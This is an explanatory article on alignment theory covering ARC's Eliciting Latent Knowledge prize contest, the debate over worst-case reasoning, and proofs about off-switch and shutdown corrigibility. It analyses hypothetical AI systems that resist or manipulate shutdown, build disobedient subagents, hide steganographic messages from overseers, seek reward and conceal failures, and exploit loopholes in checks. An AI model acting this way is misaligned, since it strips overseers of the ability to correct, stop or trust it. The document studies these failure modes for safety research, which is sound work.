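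The builder also tried penalising reporters for inconsistencies between their answers in different situations. A bad reporter would then have to keep its answers consistent, which might take more work than answering truthfully. The breaker supposed that a bad reporter could find some way to look consistent with little work. Christiano and colleagues called their argument for this possibility "very far from watertight".

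### The prize contest of 2022

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates suggestions that David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had sent the center before any contest began, and describes a way each could fail. For example, hiding a second set of sensors from the AI does not help if a simulator can, with little computation, work out where they are, predict what they will show, and report what a person would infer from all the sensor data.

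Another suggestion was to let an AI propose experiments that would expose tampering. But an experiment can itself tamper with an untouched room and make it look suspicious, so the builder might treat a room as suspicious only if a short experiment produces alarming results. In ARC's counterexample, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a trick that takes N steps to undo. A 10-step experiment can expose 200 steps of tampering, but exposing 2,100 steps takes a 200-step experiment. An experiment could tamper with an untouched room in little more than 100 steps, so the heavily tampered room would look less suspicious than the untouched one.

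ARC retroactively paid $11,000 in all for four earlier proposals, and then offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. An entry could win without solving ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample that ARC had published, so that the breaker would need a new assumption about the world to defeat it.

ARC summarized the existing counterexamples as nine features of a difficult world. For instance, the predictor's Bayes net may be enormous yet follow from a short set of rules, as a simulation of physics does. It may be possible to know what people will believe before knowing what is true. There may be no action that reveals tampering after it has happened. A strategy had to work in a world with all nine features, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. Whenever ARC posted a new counterexample under the announcement, later entries had to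 handle that too.

Entrants were also advised that, whatever score the builder proposes for training, the breaker will probably imagine a reporter that deliberately chooses its answers to optimise that score. The builder then has to explain why training would not produce such a reporter, or why the proposed strategy would work even if it did.

ARC ran the contest partly to find people who might join Christiano and Xu, then its only members. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, urged newcomers to enter because they only had to make one plausible move, and it didn't matter if the move failed. He also thought the game's quick verdicts offered some protection against "fake progress", in which theorists can spend years writing down insights that seem important without any way to tell whether they matter.

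According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by mid-January, and eight of those people received a total of $70,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not win as a board member. *ELK prize results* gives the final figures. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

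Roughly one entry in six won a prize. ARC had offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that it either found especially promising or could break only with a new idea, but no entry won this amount. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described a counterexample to each family.

### Answers that are useful to a second AI

The largest family of proposals starts from two scenes that look identical on camera, one with the diamond in place and one in which a thief has taken it. The simulator gives the same answers about both scenes and the translator does not, so a builder could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replies that a simulator could also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick any of the situations that a person would consider possible.

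Entrants responded by requiring the answers to be useful. A second AI tries to use them for a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter scores well if the second AI succeeds. Random answers are hard to use, especially for a second AI with limited computing power.

The breaker's counterexample to this is steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. A reporter could give the answers people expect and pass information to the second AI through their wording. If an answer has eight acceptable phrasings, the choice among them carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. The reporter could also hide information in its answers to questions that people do not know the answer to, since nobody would mark those answers wrong. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions can carry about a million different messages. The second AI would succeed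 at its task while the owner learned nothing about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center thought such channels were essentially always available, so it gave only an honourable mention to entries that this counterexample defeated.

Stronger entries tried to close the channels a reporter could use to pass a hidden message. Some stripped out the wording or allowed only a few possible answers, and some required the answers to different questions to be consistent, so that the reporter could not invent each one separately. The breaker then had to hide the message in a complete and consistent story about the world. The message could go in claims about events on the dark side of the moon, because they affect none of the other answers. The builder can leave out questions about the moon, but where tampering is possible, many different stories fit the video, including some with tampering and some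 without. A reporter could encode the message in its choice among them.

This may not always be practical for a reporter, so the breaker had to assume a world in which it was. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered that a substantive extra pessimistic assumption, and entries that forced the breaker to make it won prizes. ARC lists sixteen people or teams in this family.

Each such entry is useful even though its strategy is broken, because it narrows the set of worlds in which the known strategies fail. The size of the gain depends on how unlikely the extra assumption is, which the game does not measure. In its earlier reply to Dalrymple and the others, the Alignment Research Center said it was claiming only that the failures were possible. It thought it would also be interesting to find the most probable failures and estimate their probability, but it had not attempted this.

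### Answers that change smoothly

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round. His strategy starts from a thief who slides a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The thief takes one second on the first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in 1/512 of a second, between two frames of video, so nobody watching can notice.

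The tenth attempt hardly differs from the ninth, so the translator describes them in almost the same way. The simulator reports a theft for each of the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe for the tenth. A builder could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed.

To apply the penalty, the builder needs to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. The breaker supposes that the predictor stores what it knows as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" then barely changes the state but completely changes the facts it describes. Honest answers would therefore change abruptly between similar states, and the simulator's answers might well change more smoothly.

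Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly does not obviously help, because the world itself contains jumps. A slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a wall, and so where it is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center could not find a definition of smoothness that avoided such cases, or one that reliably favoured the translator.

This counterexample depends heavily on a guess about how a predictor stores facts. Researchers can examine how existing networks store them, and have since tested small versions of ELK on real models. But under the rules of the contest, Marks could not have defended the strategy by showing that today's networks do not store facts as sentences, because a future predictor might.

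Prize-winners Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas made a related proposal to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and to require each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. With a weak predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer. After that, updating the translator should take a smaller change than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center compared this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

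The breaker supposes that the predictor begins to use a second, very different method of forecasting, and gives it only a little weight at first. The translator then needs a separate translation for the new method, even though that method barely affects the predictions yet, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The resulting reporter would answer honestly about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate human answers about the rest.

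### How ARC judged the contest

ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made mistakes that it lacked the time to correct. It warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value. Akash Wasil, who took part, later questioned the judging standard and said it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce risk.

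One difficulty was deciding whether a counterexample was new. Some entrants proposed penalising reporters that look at too many of the predictor's variables, on the theory that honest answers need fewer. The breaker replied that predicting what a person will believe may take fewer variables than working out what is true. This counterexample has the same structure as the story of the careful robber but is technically different, and the Alignment Research Center found it unclear whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of them also contained ideas that needed a more complicated answer, so the Center rarely had to decide.

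The 32 prizes therefore went to entries that, in ARC's judgement, got past its own list of counterexamples. The count can't be used to estimate how often the game catches real flaws, because nobody knows which of the counterexamples would happen in practice. ARC was also both breaker and judge. Outsiders could submit counterexamples, and some sent in ones that were new to ARC, but ARC decided whether each one succeeded.

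ARC said it had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. Several proposals contained new tricks or perspectives, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC may have already covered most of the promising options, or the entrants may have shared its assumptions, since they all started from the same vault, the same two reporters and the same list of counterexamples. The contest results are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the 197 proposals amount to far fewer than 197 independent attempts, and the entrants could all have missed the same flaw in the setup they shared.

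When the ELK report appeared, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not find a worst-case solution through the contest. It later released a paper on how to formalise the presumption of independence, a more mathematical question that it described as central to its approach to ELK.

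## Whether one unlikely scenario should be enough to reject a scheme

Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, under which one counterexample defeats a strategy "regardless of how likely that is". Critics think this standard makes theorists reject schemes that would have worked.

### The case for the standard

The first argument for rejecting a scheme over one unlikely scenario is that finding a single failure story is faster than forecasting typical behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say they can check many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They also expect an ambitious target to shorten the search for a solution, if one exists, because it rules out most ideas early.

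The standard also justifies simple test cases, such as a predictor that is a tidy Bayes net, because a strategy that works in every world has to work in that one. Christiano and colleagues would find it strange if a method produced honest answers from a messy network but dishonest ones from a Bayes net, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to answer dishonestly. They expect real networks to do something like Bayes-net reasoning alongside much else, so the simple case is probably part of the real problem.

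The third argument is that a solution carries over to systems nobody has seen yet. Let f(s, w) measure how safe scheme s is in world w. Whatever probabilities anyone gives the different worlds,

min over w of f(s, w) ≤ average over w of f(s, w)

A scheme that is safe enough in the worst case is also safe enough on average, so people who disagree about how future AI will think can still agree to use it.

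The inequality does not guarantee that any scheme passes. One machine learning researcher objected that worst-case assumptions usually make problems in his field impossible, because no learning method can predict well on every conceivable set of data. Another participant in the discussion replied that this depends on the goal, since some methods can guarantee doing nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of rules, even in the worst case. Building a robot that does not deliberately murder its owner might be a similarly modest goal, though nobody has shown that it can be done.

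### An AI that looks for gaps and a training process that does not

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks researchers often confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst. He distinguished them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), shortly after noticing that he had confused two of them himself.

The first reason to reject a scheme over one unlikely scenario applies when something is optimising against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden tricks, the AI will probably find a trick they miss. Disastrous plans make up a tiny fraction of all possible plans, but that doesn't make the AI unlikely to find one, because it is searching for them.

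Training is different because gradient descent does not seek out misaligned models, though it may well produce one if most of the models it could reach are misaligned. If half of those models were aligned, Shlegeris says, humanity would have a 50% chance. A dangerous model that training never produces cannot hurt anyone, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those training could reach.

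An invented calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 models, 100 of them misaligned. A misaligned model can get past the developers' checks through any of 100 loopholes and has a 50% chance of spotting each one. Developers can either close 90 of the loopholes or change the training to rule out 90 of the misaligned models.

| Fix | Training produces a misaligned model | That model gets past the checks | Chance of disaster |
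|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| Close 90 of 100 loopholes | 10% | 99.9% | 9.99% |
| Rule out 90 of 100 misaligned models | 1.1% | nearly 100% | 1.1% |

Both fixes remove nine-tenths of the bad cases. Closing loopholes achieves almost nothing, because ten remain and the model misses all of them only once in 1,024 tries. Changing the training cuts the danger to about a ninth of what it was, because 10 of the 910 remaining models are bad, compared with 100 of 1,000 before.

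By this reasoning, a breaker who shows that training could produce the human simulator, the reporter that tells people what they would have believed anyway, should also say how likely that is. But once training has produced a human simulator, the search for gaps starts, because such a reporter passes every plan that fools people.

The two cases can also overlap during training. *Returning to ARC* describes an AI that wants to be deployed as widely as possible, and so does whatever makes it look aligned in every evaluation. If a capable model drifted towards a long-term goal of that kind, training would reinforce the drift. Gradient descent would still have no aim, but the model's efforts would now influence which models it selects. A count of possible models, like the one in the table, would then understate the danger.

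### Other reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris's next reason is generality. The inventors of public key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this is usually false, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. Similarly, some alignment researchers design training methods on the assumption that nobody can inspect a model's internal workings. They expect to have some tools for this, but want a method that works without them.

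Another reason is that extra effort may do the most good in worlds where success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose the chance of success is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem. At a chance p, the curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same small advance therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. A researcher who thinks success is likely should then prepare for worlds that are worse than expected, and one who expects failure should prepare for better ones, so the argument does not always favour pessimism. It also ignores how many people already work on each kind of world.

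Unlikely dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the data-labeling team and poison the training data, but thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. He thinks it is worth some people's time to eliminate such scenarios one by one. Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on a draft, added that planners are generally too optimistic.

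These reasons call for different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If an AI is searching for gaps, a strange action may be likely because it is the one that works, so the objector has to show that nothing is searching or that there is no gap to find. If the worry is that most trainable models are bad, the two sides should argue about how many are. A researcher who wants a general solution can agree that the scenario is improbable and still try to solve it, until someone shows that the scenario makes the problem impossible.

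ARC justifies its standard mainly by generality, so its members can count a scenario as defeating a scheme without expecting that scenario to happen. Mary Phuong, who also commented on Shlegeris's draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do. The worst-case standard is a sensible answer to the second question, but it is much weaker as advice to a developer choosing a scheme, who needs to know how likely each failure is.

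### Turner's objection

A simple calculation supports Turner's complaint that players who assume one speculative danger after another end up considering only a few unusual options. Suppose a simple method faces five independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of being real. The method works if none of them is real, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Players who assume all five are real design for a world that has a probability of only 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A scheme built for that world should also work in the easier ones, but the players may never find one, and they have rejected a method with a one-in-three chance of working.

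Turner's example is an AI that learns to want diamonds. He chose diamonds because they raise the question of how to give an AI a particular goal, without the further question of what people value. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he describes how plain rewards might be enough:

1. Developers train a model to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people carrying out tasks, some of which involve walking towards diamonds. The model now has a concept of a diamond.
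2. They reward it for approaching diamonds. They also put other objects in place of the diamonds and penalise it for approaching those.
3. They give it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. Every success strengthens the motive that led to it.
4. Once the model understands its own training, it expects that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to keep that interest.

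The breaker objects that the model might come to care about the reward instead. In response, Turner conjectures that a model that has just finished step 1 knows about AI training in general but does not represent its own training in detail. The early rewards would then reinforce a motive based on the concept it already has. Once that motive reliably leads to reward, gradient descent has little left to correct, so a motive to pursue the reward itself might never form.

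He accepts that this may be wrong, and lists what he does not know, including whether the diamond motive forms at all and whether it survives as the model becomes able to reflect on itself. If researchers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, he would add up the current probabilities, but for now they can gather evidence. He suggests that before reward training begins, they find the concepts a model uses to make decisions, and then watch which ones the rewards strengthen.

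Some researchers design elaborate reward schemes, such as debate between AI systems, because they expect simple ones to fail. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner asks why they do this when nobody can yet say what would happen if developers rewarded an AI each time it made them smile.

He also doubts that an AI has to behave well in every conceivable situation. He says that probably no person has ever met that standard, and that even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some possible situation. An AI that cares about people would try to avoid situations it expected to corrupt it. This is a fair reply to some far-fetched test cases, but it assumes that the AI already has good values, which the breaker doubts.

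Aiming for perfect behaviour might do harm. Turner imagines developers who take an AI that cares about people and train it on situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. One of these makes it believe that someone is dying outside the laboratory and that there is no time to ask permission to leave. It goes out to help and the developers penalise it, which may weaken the concern for people that they wanted to protect.

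### Demski's reply

Demski replied that the builder can answer with evidence, because he saw the game as a search through a branching tree of proposals. In the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he explained that a counterexample makes a branch look less promising but doesn't rule it out. He suspected that the problem was a habit of treating counterexamples as knockdown arguments, and offered to look for that habit in his own reasoning.

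When the builder argues only that a plan will probably work, as in the coin example, Demski warns against judging each scenario alone, because one improbable counterexample may suggest many similar ones that together are too probable to ignore. Having several independent safety arguments gives a plan some protection if one assumption fails.

Turner tried out a short exchange of this kind. The breaker said the agent might care about reward, and the builder gave reasons to think the risk was fairly low. The breaker then asked exactly which training algorithm the builder had in mind. Turner agreed that this would be productive.

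Demski and Turner still disagreed about what experiments on present models can show. Demski thought Turner's conjecture was reasonable for small networks. But he argued that a large enough network may happen to contain a small part that already pursues reward, alongside one that pursues diamonds. Something in the training would then have to favour the part that pursues diamonds. He compared experiments on today's networks to studying the ground on this side of a hill to learn what lies beyond it.

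Turner replied that the same argument would rule out every method of scoring a model, even a perfect method, and he did not think Demski believed that. He expected training to build simple features well before anything as complicated as a model of the training process. Demski said he would consider the problem of hidden deception basically solved if anyone found a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out models of the training process, but he knew of none. The simplest program that fits a large amount of data about the world may well include a model of the world, and therefore of the training process.

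Turner added that an agent could care about both diamonds and reward without much harm. Demski doubted this, because an agent that simply maximises expected value may give nearly everything to whichever goal has slightly more weight.

The evidence since 2022 somewhat favours the breaker's worry. Christiano says it has come to look more likely in the last few years that models penalised for bad behaviour will keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He also says current systems are fully aware that people are evaluating them, which makes it harder to assume that a model begins reward training with little idea of the process. But developers did not train these systems by Turner's recipe, and Christiano thinks it is unclear whether more training of the present kind would produce models that consistently seek reward.

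### When the two standards choose different schemes

Akash Wasil found ARC's justifications for the worst-case standard unconvincing and would instead rank proposals by how much they reduce risk. He wanted ARC to discuss scenarios of medium difficulty and to say, for instance, whether a strategy made the honest reporter 2% more likely. He also asked what ARC would do if powerful AI were two years away and ARC had no solution that worked in the worst case.

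Suppose a developer has one research team and two years before it trains a very capable system. Scheme A is plain reward training with carefully chosen early examples. It fails if the network comes to pursue the reward itself, which has probability d, and otherwise works 95% of the time. Scheme B combines several new techniques. Nobody can describe a scenario in which it fails on paper, but the team has only a 40% chance of getting it to work in time.

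The worst-case standard rejects A and chooses B, however small d is. Wasil's approach compares 0.95 × (1 − d) with 0.40:

| d | Scheme A works | Scheme B works | Better odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 40% | A |
| 50% | 48% | 40% | A |
| 60% | 38% | 40% | B |
| 90% | 10% | 40% | B |

The better choice changes when d is about 58%, so the team only needs enough evidence to tell which side of 58% d falls on. Suppose the team starts with d at 60% and tests scheme A on a small network. The small network pursues reward 70% of the time if the large system is going to, and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the small network shows no sign of pursuing reward, d falls to 33% and scheme A has a 63% chance of working. If the small network does pursue reward, d rises to 91% and the team should choose B. Running the test first raises the overall chance of success from 40% to about 53%.

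The test is worthless if small networks would pursue reward equally often whether or not the large one will. This is Demski's worry about the far side of the hill, and experiments can partly address this disagreement with Turner. Researchers could run the same training on networks of increasing size and check whether the result on each one predicts the result on the next. A long run of correct predictions would support Turner, but extending them to a system more capable than any before it would still be a guess.

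The developer also needs to know how good the 40% estimate is. A scheme that nobody can break on paper may still fail because its parts are hard to build. The worst-case standard doesn't count that risk unless building the parts takes so many resources that the scheme is uncompetitive.

With a second team, the developer could pursue both schemes. With d at 10%, scheme A alone works 86% of the time. Adding scheme B as a backup would raise that to about 91%, provided B's success does not depend on A's. Having the second team work on another version of A instead would add less, because both versions would fail if the network pursued reward.

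Christiano now defends ARC's work in roughly this way. He gives existing methods a 20 to 30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and thinks many could fail together because models might learn to game their training however developers set it up. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, the kind of figure Wasil asked for. A researcher can therefore use probabilities to choose which projects to fund and still apply the worst-case standard within a project. A backup method is useful only if someone notices in time that the first method has failed, and a model that pursues reward would have a reason to hide the failure.

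## Trying to prove that a scheme is safe

A proof can show that a scheme works, as long as its assumptions hold, while a breaker who runs out of ideas may have missed a counterexample. Attempting a proof is useful even when it fails. The theorist has to define a phrase like "defers to humans" exactly before deriving anything from it, and has to list every fact the derivation uses as an assumption. If the theorist cannot get from one line to the next, they can try to imagine a situation in which the earlier line is true and the later one is false. That situation is often a counterexample to the scheme.

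### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot can lose this reason if its goal is to help a person and it is unsure what that person wants.

In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U and the robot has only probabilities. The robot has three options:

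- It acts without asking, and the human gets U.
- It switches itself off, and the human gets 0.
- It proposes the action and waits. The human either allows it and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

As an invented example, suppose U is equally likely to be +4 or −6. Acting is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is +4 and stops it if U is −6, so asking the human is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 on average.

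In general, a rational human turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since this is never less than either, asking is on average at least as good as acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better. This holds even when the robot is very confident. If it puts the chance of +4 at 99%, acting is worth 3.90 and asking is worth 3.96.

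Now suppose a theorist tries to prove the same thing about humans who make mistakes. The proof breaks down at max(U, 0), because a person who errs sometimes allows a harmful action or stops a good one. If the human errs with probability e either way, asking is worth

½ × (1 − e) × 4 + ½ × e × (−6) = 2 − 5e

| Chance of human error | Ask | Switch off | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
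| 40% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

If the human errs more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to switch itself off than to ask. The failed step led to a real exception, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is already fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions contain little information, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. In their model, where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, the robot's incentive to ask is strongest when the robot is uncertain and the human is reliable.

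### Three kinds of error

One way an attempted proof can mislead is by containing a false step. In the same example, a careless theorist might replace the average of max(U, 0), which is 2, with the larger of 0 and the average of U, which is max(−1, 0) = 0, and conclude that the robot gains nothing by asking. Anyone who checks the algebra can find this error without knowing anything about robots.

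A proof can also be valid but rest on a wrong assumption. For example, the human may err half the time, or the robot may not be uncertain in the way the proof requires. Catching this means comparing the assumptions with the intended system.

A proof can also be correct, and its assumptions true, when the theorem differs from what the theorist meant to prove. The first part of the off-switch theorem establishes that asking is never worse than the alternatives, but it may be only equally good. A developer who took this to mean that the robot will always ask would be relying on an unproved claim. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives another example, in which an AI tool for proving inequalities produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

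### Carey's faulty robots

Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +4, when it is really worth −6. It expects a value of 4 from acting and also 4 from asking a perfectly rational human, so it sees no benefit in asking. If it thinks the human errs even 1% of the time, it expects only 3.96 from asking, so it acts without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* covers this case in a corollary, which shows that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

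*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a small programming mistake could produce such a robot. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values by observing the human. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance and only the human knows which. A safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

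The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, the human actually loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, whereas the human can never gain more than 2 in a game. The human therefore loses on average with any strategy. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

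Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This strategy earns an average of 0.9 per game. But if the faulty robot can find a route around the point where the command works, it will do so, and the average becomes negative again.

The original theorem is still true, because it assumed that the robot's beliefs about the human's values were correct, and Carey's robots violate that assumption. The objection is still serious, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong with the system. A guarantee that holds only if the programmers made no such mistakes is of limited use. Carey recommends looking for guarantees that require less of the system to be correct, such as one small module that people have verified.

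### How the list of assumptions grew

Other critics found further assumptions in the off-switch theorem. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice would approve 90% of the time, and the booking would then be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

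Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. If Rob hears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m. Rob does better to book without asking if it mishears more than about one answer in 82. The theorem guarantees that asking has some advantage, but the advantage can be so small that an ordinary imperfection cancels it.

Rob must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An assistant designed to pay special attention to worst cases may rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems would only approximate it. Neth argues that an agent that sees any chance of updating wrongly will sometimes do better to refuse free information.

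The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. The robot and the human have the same payoff in this game, so the robot avoids shutdown for the human's benefit. An onlooker who lacked the robot's information might struggle to tell this from a malfunction.

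Finally, the robot has to need the human's answer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a caveat from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a related objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it might ask, but no answer would persuade it to stop making paperclips.

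None of these critics found a false step in the proof. They disagree with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about which robots anyone is likely to build, and the proof helped make that disagreement clear. A developer can use the resulting list to check how reliable the human is, how uncertain the robot is, and what else the robot can learn from.

### A design and its counterexamples

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, began with the properties they wanted and looked for a design that had them. An agent with a shutdown button should:

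1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Their simplest design gives the agent a normal score if nobody presses the button and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. The second score is hard to choose. In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can manipulate them to move that chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so reduces the value of normal operation to 9.

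| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

A low score makes the agent prevent shutdown, and a high score makes it seek shutdown. A score of 10 works here, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery and could achieve far more, it would have an incentive to stop people from pressing the button.

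Soares and colleagues therefore tried a technique from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it were somehow indifferent to the explosion. To create this indifference, the design adds a correction to the shutdown score after each possible action a:

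f(a) = (average normal score if nobody presses) − (average shutdown score if somebody presses)

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press. This seems to satisfy the second and third requirements.

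They then described two situations in which the design fails. In one, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Suppose a version that ignores shutdown commands has a normal score of 100 and a shutdown score of −1,000, while a version that obeys them scores 99 and 0. The correction is 1,100 for the disobedient version and 99 for the obedient one. If someone presses the button, the disobedient version scores −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 and the obedient one scores 0 + 99 = 99. The agent writes the disobedient version to gain one point, which violates the fourth requirement.

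In the other, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the normal score in that case is 10. The correction makes the shutdown case worth 10 as well, so building the arm is worth 10, and the agent arranges to be shut down if the coin lands tails. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive so that people would press it.

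The proof is correct, but it covers only an agent that sacrifices some of its normal score to influence the button. The requirements were about any attempt to influence it, and building the arm involves no such sacrifice. The researchers noticed this gap because they had written the requirements down separately. They concluded that even this simple problem was "wide-open", and that perhaps no simple combination of the two scores could solve it.

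### Impossibility results as a guide to what to change

Later researchers tried to prove that whole classes of design must fail. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all five requirements across a broad class of environments. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions.

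Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about agents in general, including many that Soares and colleagues did not consider. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause one. The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference.

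Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3 facts. It prefers a long life with 4 facts to a long life with 3, so it must also prefer the long life with 4 to the short life with 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. The third theorem shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes give up something now to influence the shutdown button later.

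Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a solution, since any agent that leaves its button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. The most promising candidate is completeness, the condition that an agent choosing between any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate it. For example, someone who cannot choose between a career in music and one in law may still be unable to choose if the law firm offers an extra $100. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Thornley (2025) proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, imply a property called Neutrality+, and argues that this property keeps an agent shutdownable.

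Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts the first theorem but denies that it shows people would struggle to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent does not care, all else being equal, whether it has tried to manipulate its button. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

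Thornley anticipated part of this reply, and doubts that developers could be confident they had trained a strong and general enough aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. They disagree about what training produces, and more mathematics on the same assumptions cannot settle that.

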